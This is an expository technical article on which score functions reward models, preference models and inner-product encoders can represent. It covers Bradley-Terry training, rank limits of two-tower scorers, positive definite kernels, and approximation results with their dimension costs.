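# What functions learned reward and preference models can represent

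## Background: scorers, score tables and function classes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on human judgements of their output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The preferences affect the language model only through those scores, so it cannot learn from them any distinction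 that the reward model cannot express.

A preference model takes a prompt with two responses and returns the probability that the first is better. The field uses the term loosely, and Lambert himself labels a reward model a "Preference Model" in one place. The important difference is that a reward model scores one response at a time, while a preference model takes both as input. A language model prompted to judge two answers side by side, a common substitute for human annotators, is a preference model in this sense.

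### From comparisons to rewards

Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the responses "Paris" and "I don't know". An annotator looks at both and picks "Paris". That is a choice and not a number, so training a scorer on it takes some assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, turns this into

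$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The log-odds of that preference equal the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$. If "Paris" has reward 2 and "I don't know" has reward 0, the model predicts that the judge picks "Paris" about 88% of the time.

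Training turns the formula round. For a comparison in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With the rewards just given, the loss is about 0.13 if the annotator picked "Paris" and 2.13 if the annotator picked "I don't know". Minimising the average loss over a dataset of comparisons is the same as choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, used this loss to train a reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It added a linear predictor to the language model's last hidden layer and trained for a single pass over the data; longer training gave no improvement.

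The formula depends only on differences in reward. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. We therefore can't tell from such data whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

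### Two ways to score a pair

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The length $d$ of the list is the embedding dimension. The inner product of two vectors of the same length multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$\langle u, v \rangle = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d.$$

A two-tower scorer encodes its two inputs separately and returns the inner product of the two vectors, $s(x,y) = \langle f(x), g(y) \rangle$. The name comes from research on search engines. *Hypencoder* (2025), a paper from that field, uses "two tower" and "bi-encoder" interchangeably, and "dual encoder" is also common. A joint encoder, or cross-encoder, reads both inputs together in one pass before producing a score.

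Search engines often use both kinds of scorer. In the standard pipeline, as *Autoregressive Ranking* (Rozonoyer, You and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a two-tower scorer picks out candidates from a large collection and a joint encoder then reorders them. The two-tower scorer goes first because it needs less computation. A search engine can encode every document once, store the vectors, and compare each new query with them using simple arithmetic, whereas a joint encoder has to run again for every pair of query and document. The vectors are also short. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical embedding dimension at 4,096 or less, and cites one retrieval model that searches about 20 million passages with vectors of length 768. However, a two-tower scorer can relate the query to the document only through the inner product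 at the end.

### The score table and its rank

A score table has a row for each prompt and a column for each response, and each cell contains the score of that prompt-response pair. The small table below uses invented scores.

| | "Paris" | "Rome" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| What is the capital of Italy? | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Name a capital city in Europe. | 1 | 1 | 0 |

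A two-tower scorer with embedding dimension 2 can reproduce this table. Let the three prompts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the three responses the vectors (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (0, 0). The score of "Paris" on the Italian question is then 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1, and the other eight scores also match the table. Dimension 1 is too small because every score would be one number for the prompt times one number for the response. Any two rows that are not all zeros would then be multiples of each other, and the first two rows of this table are not.

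The rank of a score table is the smallest embedding dimension $d$ in which a two-tower scorer reproduces it exactly. This is the ordinary rank of linear algebra, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the vectors of the first inputs and the columns of $V$ are those of the second, the table is the product $U^{\top}V$, and the smallest $d$ for which such a factorisation exists is the rank by definition. In the example, the third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2.

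Someone who cannot name any European capital has arguably done worse than someone who is unsure about France, so the bottom right entry could be −1 instead of 0. This change raises the table's rank to 3, and no two-tower scorer of dimension 2 can reproduce the new table, however large its encoders are or however long it is trained.

Even so, it can reproduce the *preferences* in that table. Adding 1 to every entry of the third row makes it 2, 2, 0, which is twice the sum of the first two rows, so the rank is back at 2. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a scorer of dimension 2 can match the original table's preferences exactly, though with different rewards. Adding a constant to each row changes the rank of any table by at most one, so this saves at most one dimension, which hardly matters for a table of rank 5,000. Weller and colleagues use the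 same bound on the change in rank when they move from a separate cut-off for each query to a single cut-off at zero.

A joint encoder instead computes the score in each cell from both texts together, and its design does not force any row to be a combination of the others.

### Function classes and universal approximation

The function class of a design is the set of all functions it can compute as its parameters vary. Training selects one of them. For two-tower scorers of dimension 2, the class contains only functions whose score tables all have rank 2 or less. Function classes can also be defined for feedforward networks. A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a function class for all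 feedforward networks of a given width and depth.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a universal approximator as a class of functions that, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, contains a member within $\varepsilon$ of that function at every point of the region. A classical theorem states that feedforward networks with one hidden layer of unrestricted width have this property if the activation is continuous and not a polynomial. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which gives a short history of the result, notes that the condition on the activation is also necessary. For example, a network with one hidden layer and a cubic activation outputs a sum of cubic polynomials, which is a polynomial of degree at most three however many units the network has.

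For a single input, Zhao illustrates the positive half by building a staircase out of units that switch on when the input passes a certain point. Each unit adds the amount by which the target function has changed since the previous step, so the output matches the target at each step. If the target is never steeper than a slope of 5, fifty steps keep the error below 0.1 across an interval of length one. Smooth activations can approximate the switches as closely as needed.

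Rozonoyer and colleagues find that a dual encoder with too small an embedding dimension cannot produce some rankings, even if its two encoders can compute any function. The possible scores therefore depend on how the design combines the vectors as well as on how good the vectors are. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms*, study scorers that combine the vectors by inner product, $\langle \varphi(x), \psi(y) \rangle$, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are neural networks. The functions these scorers can approximate depend on whether the two encoders are the same network. A single shared encoder can approximate only positive definite kernels, a restricted family of symmetric scores.

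### Representing, approximating and learning

"The model can't capture this preference" may mean any of several things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Saying that a scorer cannot represent a function may mean that no setting of its weights computes the function. This is the usual meaning in theorems about scorers. Rozonoyer and colleagues, for example, count a design as able to solve a ranking task if some choice of parameters solves it, regardless of how those parameters might be found. Computing a function exactly is also different from approximating it arbitrarily closely. A Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards never assigns a preference probability 1, since $\sigma$ never reaches 1, but a reward gap of 10 already gives 0.99995, which is close enough for most purposes. The rank limit is different, because tables of rank 2 cannot approximate a table of rank 3 arbitrarily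 closely.

The claim may instead be about size. The staircase needs fifty steps for one input. Extending it to ten inputs in the obvious way takes a grid of $50^{10}$ cells, about $10^{17}$, which is too many to build. The theorem still holds because it sets no limit on width. Better rates exist for functions whose high-frequency content is small enough. For these, Zhao cites Barron's theorem, by which $k$ hidden units achieve an average squared error of order $1/k$. In two-tower scorers, both the size of the encoders and the embedding dimension matter, and larger encoders can't compensate for an embedding dimension that is too small.

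The third possibility is that good weights exist at a feasible size and training misses them. Suppose the annotators in the capital-city example only ever compared "Paris" with "Rome". Nothing in their choices would fix the reward of "I don't know", and a scorer that fits the data perfectly could rank it first on every prompt. Jiao and colleagues keep such failures apart by bounding the expected excess loss of a trained network, over the best that any predictor could achieve, with a sum:

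$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + 2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ is the gap between the best member of the function class and the best possible predictor. The other two errors are taken in expectation. The statistical error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}}$ measures how far average loss on the training sample can differ from average loss on fresh data, and the optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ measures how far the training algorithm falls short of minimising the training loss. More data reduces the statistical error and a better algorithm reduces the optimisation error, but neither changes the approximation error. So if a class provably lacks a function, no model in that class can compute it, however it is trained. Even if the class provably contains the function, a trained model may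 not compute it.

### Where an inner product can enter

Almost every modern scorer uses inner products. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use them in every layer to relate one position in a text to another, and the standard reward model also ends in one. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes its reward as $\mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}\mathbf{W}_r$, the hidden vector at the last token multiplied by a vector of weights. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the same method, in which the outputs at all earlier tokens go unused. But these weights are the same for every prompt-response pair, and the hidden vector already depends on the prompt and response together. Rank limits the prompt-by-response table only when the score is an inner product of two vectors, one computed from the prompt alone and the other from the response alone. We therefore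 need to know which two things a design's inner product is between, and there are four candidates.

*Prompt and response.* This is the two-tower scorer from the capital-city table. The best-known similar models outside text search are image-text models such as CLIP, which encode a caption and a picture separately and can score how well they match.

A scorer meant to reflect many people's tastes can use one vector for each user and one for each response. Each row of the score table then represents a user, and the table's rank limits how many independent ways users' tastes can differ.

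A score table can have responses as both its rows and its columns, which makes it square. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a preference model of this kind. It encodes each response as a vector and scores a pair of responses as $\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{v}_j$. The fixed matrix $\mathbf{R}$ rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so the score is the inner product of one response's vector with a rotated copy of the other's. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same construction, with vectors that depend on both the prompt and the response.

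*Hidden state and token.* To choose its next token, a word or piece of a word, a language model takes the inner product of its current hidden vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. One version of Mistral 7B has 32,768 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, according to Rozonoyer and colleagues. The table of these inner products, with a row for each context and a column for each token, therefore has rank at most 4,096, far below its number of columns. This table is relevant to rewards because some training methods compute an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model.

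## One shared encoder: inner products and positive definite kernels

The simplest two-tower scorer uses the same encoder for both inputs, so that $s(x,y) = \langle f(x), f(y) \rangle$. This design, also called a siamese network, suits inputs of one kind, such as two responses being compared for similarity. It also works for a prompt and a response, since one network can process both. The score table has the same inputs along its rows and columns, and it is symmetric because swapping two vectors does not change their inner product. The only other restriction on these scores concerns the table's eigenvalues.

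### Every such score is a positive definite kernel

A kernel, in this branch of mathematics, is a function that takes two inputs from the same set and returns a number. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, define a positive definite kernel by a condition on its tables. The kernel $k$ must be symmetric, and for every finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and all real weights $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it must satisfy

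$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \;\ge\; 0.$$

A symmetric table satisfies this inequality for all weights exactly when it has no negative eigenvalue. Some mathematicians prefer the name "positive semidefinite" because the sum can be zero.

The score of a shared encoder always meets the condition. Since the inner product is linear in each of its two vectors, the weights can move inside it:

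$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle = \Big\langle \sum_i c_i f(x_i),\, \sum_j c_j f(x_j) \Big\rangle = \Big\| \sum_i c_i f(x_i) \Big\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, which completes the proof. The proof requires no assumptions about $f$, so it applies to networks of every size and every embedding dimension.

Two inputs with weights 1 and −1 already give a useful consequence:

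$$s(x,y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(x,x) + s(y,y)\big).$$

Two different inputs can't score higher together than the average of their scores with themselves. If a developer used one encoder for prompts and responses and scaled every vector to length one, each text would score 1 with itself and at most 1 with any other text. A response that merely repeated the prompt "What is the capital of France?" would therefore get the highest possible score, at least as high as the score for "Paris".

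### Scores outside the class

The smallest interesting counterexample has two items, and its score is 0 when the items compared are the same and 1 when they differ.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

With weights (1, −1), the two diagonal entries contribute nothing and each off-diagonal entry contributes −1, so the sum is −2. The table is symmetric, but its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so no shared encoder can produce it.

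A shared encoder can't approximate the target closely either. If every entry of its table were within $e$ of the target, the off-diagonal score would be at least $1-e$ and the diagonal scores at most $e$. The inequality above then gives $1-e \le e$, so $e$ is at least one half. A scorer that returned one half for every pair would have the same error without distinguishing the items at all. A shared encoder also can't reproduce the order of the entries. The correct order requires $s(a,b)$ to exceed $s(a,a)$ in row a and $s(b,b)$ in row b, but $s(a,b)$ can't exceed the average of those two scores.

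The inner product $s(x,y)$ from a shared encoder cannot represent "better than" because it is symmetric, meaning $s(y,x) = s(x,y)$. Let $a(x,y)$ be the log-odds that a judge prefers $x$ to $y$. Swapping the responses flips the sign, so $a$ is antisymmetric, meaning $a(y,x) = -a(x,y)$. A score that is both symmetric and antisymmetric equals its own negative, so it is zero for every pair. Altabaa and Lafferty likewise give order as an example of a relation that symmetric inner products cannot capture.

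A shared encoder can't closely approximate these preferences either. In the Bradley-Terry example with rewards 2 and 0, the log-odds are 2 for "Paris" over "I don't know" and −2 for the reverse. A shared encoder gives the same number for both orders, so it misses at least one target by 2 or more. The best single number is 0, which predicts that the judge picks each response half the time.

Antisymmetric scores satisfy the inequality in the definition because the terms for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ cancel, so the sum is always zero. Gheondea (2025), in *An Operator Theoretical Approach to Mercer's Theorem*, notes that for real numbers the inequality does not imply symmetry, and gives the table with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) as an example. The definition therefore needs to require both symmetry and the inequality, and relaxing only the inequality would still exclude preferences because they are not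 symmetric.

### From a kernel back to an encoder

Conversely, a shared encoder can approximate any continuous positive definite kernel on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy.

The idea is easiest to see when $K$ is a finite symmetric table. Such a table has real eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of length one, and it equals $\sum_k \lambda_k u_k u_k^{\top}$. If item $i$ is given the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ times the $i$-th entry of $u_k$, the inner products of these vectors reproduce $K$ exactly. The argument needs positive definiteness only to ensure that no eigenvalue is negative, so that the square roots are real.

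Mercer's theorem, from 1909, extends this decomposition to infinitely many inputs. If $k$ is a continuous positive definite kernel on a closed and bounded region, then

$$k(x,y) = \lambda_1\,\psi_1(x)\,\psi_1(y) + \lambda_2\,\psi_2(x)\,\psi_2(y) + \lambda_3\,\psi_3(x)\,\psi_3(y) + \cdots,$$

where none of the numbers $\lambda_i$ is negative. The functions $\psi_i$ are continuous and play the part of eigenvectors: integrating $k(x,y)\,\psi_i(y)$ over $y$ gives $\lambda_i \psi_i(x)$. The series also converges uniformly, which means that some finite number of terms brings the error below a given tolerance for all pairs at once. Gheondea considers this the most important conclusion of the theorem, and notes that the proof in one of the main monographs on the subject leaves it out.

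Okuno, Hada and Shimodaira (2018), in *A probabilistic framework for multi-view feature learning with many-to-many associations*, combined Mercer's theorem with universal approximation to show that inner products of neural network embeddings can approximate positive definite kernels. Their example was cosine similarity, which is positive definite. A network with 1,000 hidden units approximated it poorly when the embedding had 2 dimensions and very well when it had many more.

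Altabaa and Lafferty prove a version that also bounds the number of neurons. Their argument divides the permitted error $\varepsilon$ into two halves.

The first half pays for cutting off Mercer's series. Let $d_k(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of terms that leaves an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of inputs. Keep $d = d_k(\varepsilon/2)$ terms. The truncated sum is the inner product of two outputs of a single encoder,

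$$\varphi(x) = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\psi_1(x),\, \dots,\, \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\psi_d(x)\big),$$

so $d$ becomes the embedding dimension.

The second half pays for replacing each coordinate of $\varphi$ with a network. Suppose that every coordinate is at most $C$ in absolute value and that the networks are within $\delta$ of their targets. If $p$ and $q$ are the correct values of a coordinate for the two inputs, and $p'$ and $q'$ the networks' values, then

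$$pq - p'q' = p(q-q') + q'(p-p').$$

The right-hand side is at most $2C\delta + \delta^2$ in size. Adding up $d$ coordinates gives an error of at most $2Cd\delta + d\delta^2$. Altabaa and Lafferty set $\delta = \varepsilon/(4Cd)$, which makes the first term exactly $\varepsilon/2$. Their proof overlooks the much smaller second term, but a slightly smaller $\delta$ makes room for it. If $N(\delta)$ neurons are enough to approximate one coordinate to within $\delta$, the whole encoder needs at most

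$$d_k(\varepsilon/2) \cdot N\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{4C\, d_k(\varepsilon/2)}\right)$$

neurons. The number of terms appears twice in this bound because each extra term adds another function to approximate and also tightens the accuracy that all of them need.

That number depends on how fast the eigenvalues shrink, called the spectral decay. Suppose no $\psi_i$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the terms after the tenth add up to less than 0.001. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it takes about a thousand terms to guarantee that the rest add up to less than 0.001.

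A kernel's eigenvalues tend to decay more slowly when the inputs have many coordinates. In *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability*, Okuno, Kim and Shimodaira (2019) show that for continuously differentiable kernels on $m$-dimensional inputs, under some further conditions on the eigenfunctions, the error after $K$ terms is at most of order $K^{-1/m}$. For $m = 10$, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many terms. The error can shrink much faster for smoother kernels.

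The networks themselves can also need many neurons. For one hidden layer and coordinates of bounded steepness, Altabaa and Lafferty's neuron count grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^m$, before accounting for the growth in the number of terms. If the coordinates satisfy Barron's smoothness condition, this factor falls to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the guarantee is then for average squared error rather than for every pair. Both counts are for approximating each coordinate separately. Real encoders share hidden units among coordinates, so they may need fewer neurons.

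These results hold only if the embedding dimension can grow. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ is positive definite, and its table of values on any $n$ distinct inputs has full rank $n$, so no shared encoder of finite dimension reproduces it exactly on a region with infinitely many points. A finite dimension is enough for any fixed tolerance, but the dimension needed grows without bound as the tolerance approaches zero.

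### Functions of one input: reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces

Mercer's theorem requires a region to integrate over, but Hofmann and colleagues describe a construction that works for any set of inputs, including texts. It represents each input $x$ by a function $k(\cdot,x)$, which gives the score of every input with $x$. Weighted sums of these functions form a vector space, whose inner product follows from the rule $\langle k(\cdot,x), k(\cdot,y) \rangle = k(x,y)$. Adding the limits of sequences in this space makes it a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The map from $x$ to $k(\cdot,x)$ is then an encoder, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, whose inner products are exactly the kernel. Each function $g$ in the space also scores single inputs, with $g(x) = \langle g, k(\cdot,x) \rangle$. If the kernel comes from an ordinary encoder $f$, these functions are the linear read-outs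 $\langle w, f(x) \rangle$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. The weights can have any sign, so if the space contains $g$, it also contains $-g$. For the Gaussian kernel, the functions in the space come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Positive definiteness thus restricts the scores of pairs but not the scores of single items. It does not restrict a reward of the form $\langle w, f(x) \rangle$ or the difference between two such rewards, even though that difference is antisymmetric.

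### First repair: a shift for each item

Negative squared distance, $-\|x-y\|^2$, is a natural measure of similarity that a shared encoder cannot match. Okuno and colleagues prove this by averaging both functions over all pairs of points in the cube $[-M,M]^p$. The average of $\langle f(x), f(y) \rangle$ is the squared length of the average of $f(x)$, so it is at least zero. The average of $-\|x-y\|^2$ is $-2pM^2/3$. The mean absolute error is therefore at least $2pM^2/3$ in every embedding dimension, which is the same error as a scorer that always returns 0.

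The repair adds one number for each item:

$$s(x,y) = \langle f(x), f(y) \rangle + u(x) + u(y),$$

where $u$ is a second network with a single output. Okuno and Shimodaira (2018), in *On representation power of neural network-based graph embedding and beyond*, first proposed this shifted inner product. It represents negative squared distance exactly, since

$$-\|x-y\|^2 = \langle \sqrt{2}\,x, \sqrt{2}\,y \rangle - \|x\|^2 - \|y\|^2.$$

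Adding the shift enlarges the class to the conditionally positive definite kernels, which are the symmetric kernels that satisfy the inequality in the definition whenever the weights sum to zero. Every shifted inner product is in this class because the shifts contribute $2\left(\sum_i c_i\right)\left(\sum_j c_j u(x_j)\right)$ to the weighted sum. This term is zero when $\sum_i c_i = 0$, leaving a squared length.

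For the converse, Okuno and colleagues fix a reference input $z$ and rearrange the target kernel $k$:

$$k_0(x,y) = k(x,y) - k(x,z) - k(z,y) + k(z,z).$$

An older theorem shows that $k_0$ is positive definite exactly when $k$ is conditionally positive definite, so a shared encoder can approximate $k_0$. Each term subtracted in the formula depends on only one input, so a network for $u$ can approximate these terms and add them back. The additional kernels this covers include negative Euclidean distance and negative distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry well suited to trees.

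This requires one extra output per item. A single constant shared by all items is nearly enough in theory, but its size has to grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks. Okuno and colleagues warn that large values can make training unstable.

The shift matters when the sizes of the scores count, for example when a model turns them into probabilities. If only the order matters, a plain shared encoder may be enough, though it may need more dimensions. The Gaussian kernel needs no shift, and because it falls steadily as distance grows, it ranks items in the same order as negative squared distance.

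The shift doesn't fix the table with 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The weights that showed the problem were 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the shifts cancel and the sum is still −2. The shift does fix the table with −1 in place of 1, because that table is the identity matrix with a shift of −1/2 for each item.

### Second repair: weights that may be negative

Kim, Okuno and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Weighted Inner Product for Universal Approximation of General Similarities*, multiply each coordinate by a learned weight:

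$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\, f_k(x)\, f_k(y).$$

The weights can be negative, so the score can have negative eigenvalues. For the 0-and-1 table, a can have the vector (1, 1) and b the vector (1, −1), with weights 1/2 and −1/2. Each item then scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 with itself, and the two score 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 with each other. The same method works for every symmetric finite table, since each has real eigenvalues that can serve as the weights. For infinitely many inputs, the kernels within reach are, again up to approximation, the differences between two positive definite kernels, which include all the shifted inner products.

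Okuno and colleagues had already proposed subtracting one inner product from another, which gives the same class of functions. That version requires the developer to choose how many coordinates count positively and how many negatively. On a network of 877 linked web pages, with 100 dimensions, Kim and colleagues found that its accuracy at predicting links ranged from 64.31 to 82.58 depending on the split, while learned weights gave 82.93. In a related test on the same data, the two methods reached the same accuracy, but trying five splits took about 110 minutes and training with learned weights took about 20.

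In both versions, an item can score negatively with itself, so the score no longer corresponds to lengths and angles in ordinary space.

Kim and colleagues compared the designs on WordNet, a database that links words to broader terms, such as "dog" to "mammal". Their version had 37,623 words and 312,885 links. The encoder took a 300-dimensional vector for each word and had two hidden layers of 2,000 units. The first test trained it on all the links and measured how well it reconstructed them. The second trained it on 64% of the words and measured how well it predicted links for unseen words, averaged over ten random splits. Accuracy was measured by ROC-AUC, the percentage of cases in which a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, so guessing gives 50.

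| Score | Reconstruction, 10 dimensions | Reconstruction, 100 dimensions | New words, 10 dimensions | New words, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 79.95 | 74.97 | 67.25 | 65.38 |
| With a shift per item | 98.78 | 99.77 | 90.42 | 92.09 |
| Difference of two inner products | 99.65 | 99.90 | 95.99 | 96.41 |
| With learned weights | 99.64 | 99.87 | 95.07 | 96.51 |

The ranking agrees with the theory, and the gap between the plain inner product and the rest is large, but the function class can't explain all of the results. The plain inner product did worse with 100 dimensions than with 10, even though a 100-dimensional encoder can set 90 coordinates to zero and behave like a 10-dimensional one. That drop must come from training, or from the difference between the training loss and the accuracy measure.

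The training loss also left out the score of each word with itself, so these diagonal entries could take any value. Adding a large enough number to every diagonal entry makes any symmetric table positive definite, so vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could match every other entry exactly. Positive definiteness was therefore an obstacle in this experiment only when combined with an embedding dimension far below 37,623, or with an encoder too limited to give each word the vector it needed.

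Neither a shift nor a weighted product can express "better than", because both leave the score symmetric. The shift adds $u(x) + u(y)$ in either order, and the weighted product doesn't change when its factors are swapped. A pair score that depends on order needs either separate encoders for its two inputs or a product that changes sign when the inputs are swapped.

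## Two separate encoders: any continuous score, at a price in dimension

A two-tower scorer with two different encoders, $s(x,y) = \langle f(x), g(y) \rangle$, can approximate every continuous score on a closed and bounded region, including asymmetric scores and scores with negative eigenvalues. The positive definite condition no longer applies, because its proof rewrites a weighted sum of scores as a squared length, which works only if both vectors come from the same encoder. However, the approximation may require a very large embedding dimension.

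### Any finite table

With finitely many inputs, separate encoders can match any score table exactly. Let $f$ map the input for row $i$ to a one-hot vector, with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ map the input for column $j$ to column $j$ of the table. The inner product of the two vectors is then the table's entry in row $i$ and column $j$. Altabaa and Lafferty prove a version that needs only as many dimensions as the rank of the table $R$. It factorises the table as $R = P^{\top}Q$ and uses the columns of $P$ and $Q$ as the vectors.

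Two separate encoders can represent the scores that a shared encoder could not. For the table with 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it, $f$ can map a to (1, 0) and b to (0, 1), while $g$ maps a to (0, 1) and b to (1, 0). Separate encoders can also represent "better than". If $r$ is a reward, the encoders $f(x) = (r(x), 1)$ and $g(y) = (1, -r(y))$ give $r(x) - r(y)$, the Bradley-Terry log-odds, in two dimensions for any number of responses.

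Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, so the lemma applies to them in principle. However, it guarantees only that the dimension need not exceed the number of inputs, and a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows more than $10^{451}$ texts of 100 tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty suggest that syntax and meaning may keep the rank of tables over language much lower, but they do not measure that rank.

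### From finite tables to continuous scores

Altabaa and Lafferty handle infinitely many inputs by reducing the problem to a finite table. Let $r$ be a continuous score whose two inputs lie in a closed and bounded region with $m$ coordinates. Then for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that moving each input by at most $\delta$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$.

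The construction spreads points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ evenly over the region and assigns every input to its nearest point. This cuts the region into $n$ cells, and with enough points no cell is wider than $\delta$.

A small network then computes a one-hot code for the cell. For each ordered pair of points $x_k$ and $x_j$, the first layer has a unit that switches on when the input is at least as close to $x_k$ as to $x_j$. This takes one weighted sum and a threshold, since the condition is equivalent to

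$$\langle x_k - x_j,\, x \rangle \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\langle x_k - x_j,\, x_k + x_j \rangle.$$

The second layer has one unit per cell. Unit $k$ switches on when $x_k$ wins all $n-1$ of its comparisons. We call the resulting code $\eta(x)$.

The last step is the finite case again. Let $R$ be the table of scores between the chosen points, factor it as $P^{\top}Q$, and set $f(x) = P\eta(x)$ and $g(y) = Q\eta(y)$. If $x$ is in cell $i$ and $y$ is in cell $j$, then

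$$\langle f(x), g(y) \rangle = \eta(x)^{\top} R\, \eta(y) = r(x_i, x_j),$$

which is within $\varepsilon$ of $r(x,y)$.

The two "separate" encoders in this construction share the whole network $\eta$ and differ only in the final matrix. Kim and colleagues' weighted inner product also amounts to a shared network with two final layers, but its score stays symmetric because one layer only rescales the coordinates of the other.

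The guarantee holds for almost every pair. The exceptions are pairs on the boundary between two cells, where both cells' units switch on and the scorer adds up several entries of $R$. These boundaries have no volume, but a network with smooth activations replaces each sharp switch with a steep slope, so it can be wrong in a thin zone around the boundary.

Other proofs close this gap. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, had already shown that two-layer networks can bring the error below any tolerance for every pair at once. A short proof in *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024), which describes a recommendation system for fashion, uses polynomials. Some polynomial comes within $\varepsilon$ of any continuous function on a closed box, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Each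 term of the polynomial is a part that depends on $x$ times a part that depends on $y$, so it supplies one coordinate of each vector. For example,

$$-(x-y)^2 = \langle (-x^2,\, 2x,\, -1),\, (1,\, y,\, y^2) \rangle.$$

A plain shared encoder cannot match negative squared distance, however many dimensions it uses, but separate encoders need only three dimensions to match it when the inputs are single numbers.

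### How the cost grows

In the cell construction, the number of cells $n$ grows like $\delta^{-m}$. The embedding dimension can be as large as $n$, and the coding network has $n(n-1) + n = n^2$ units.

If the score takes two single numbers and has slope at most 5 in each, the fifty steps of the earlier staircase become fifty cells, which give the same accuracy with at most 50 dimensions and 2,500 units. With ten coordinates per input, the same spacing raises the bound on the dimension to about $10^{17}$ and the number of units to about $10^{34}$. Altabaa and Lafferty point out that no approximation method can avoid exponential growth in $2m$ if it assumes only that the score is continuous.

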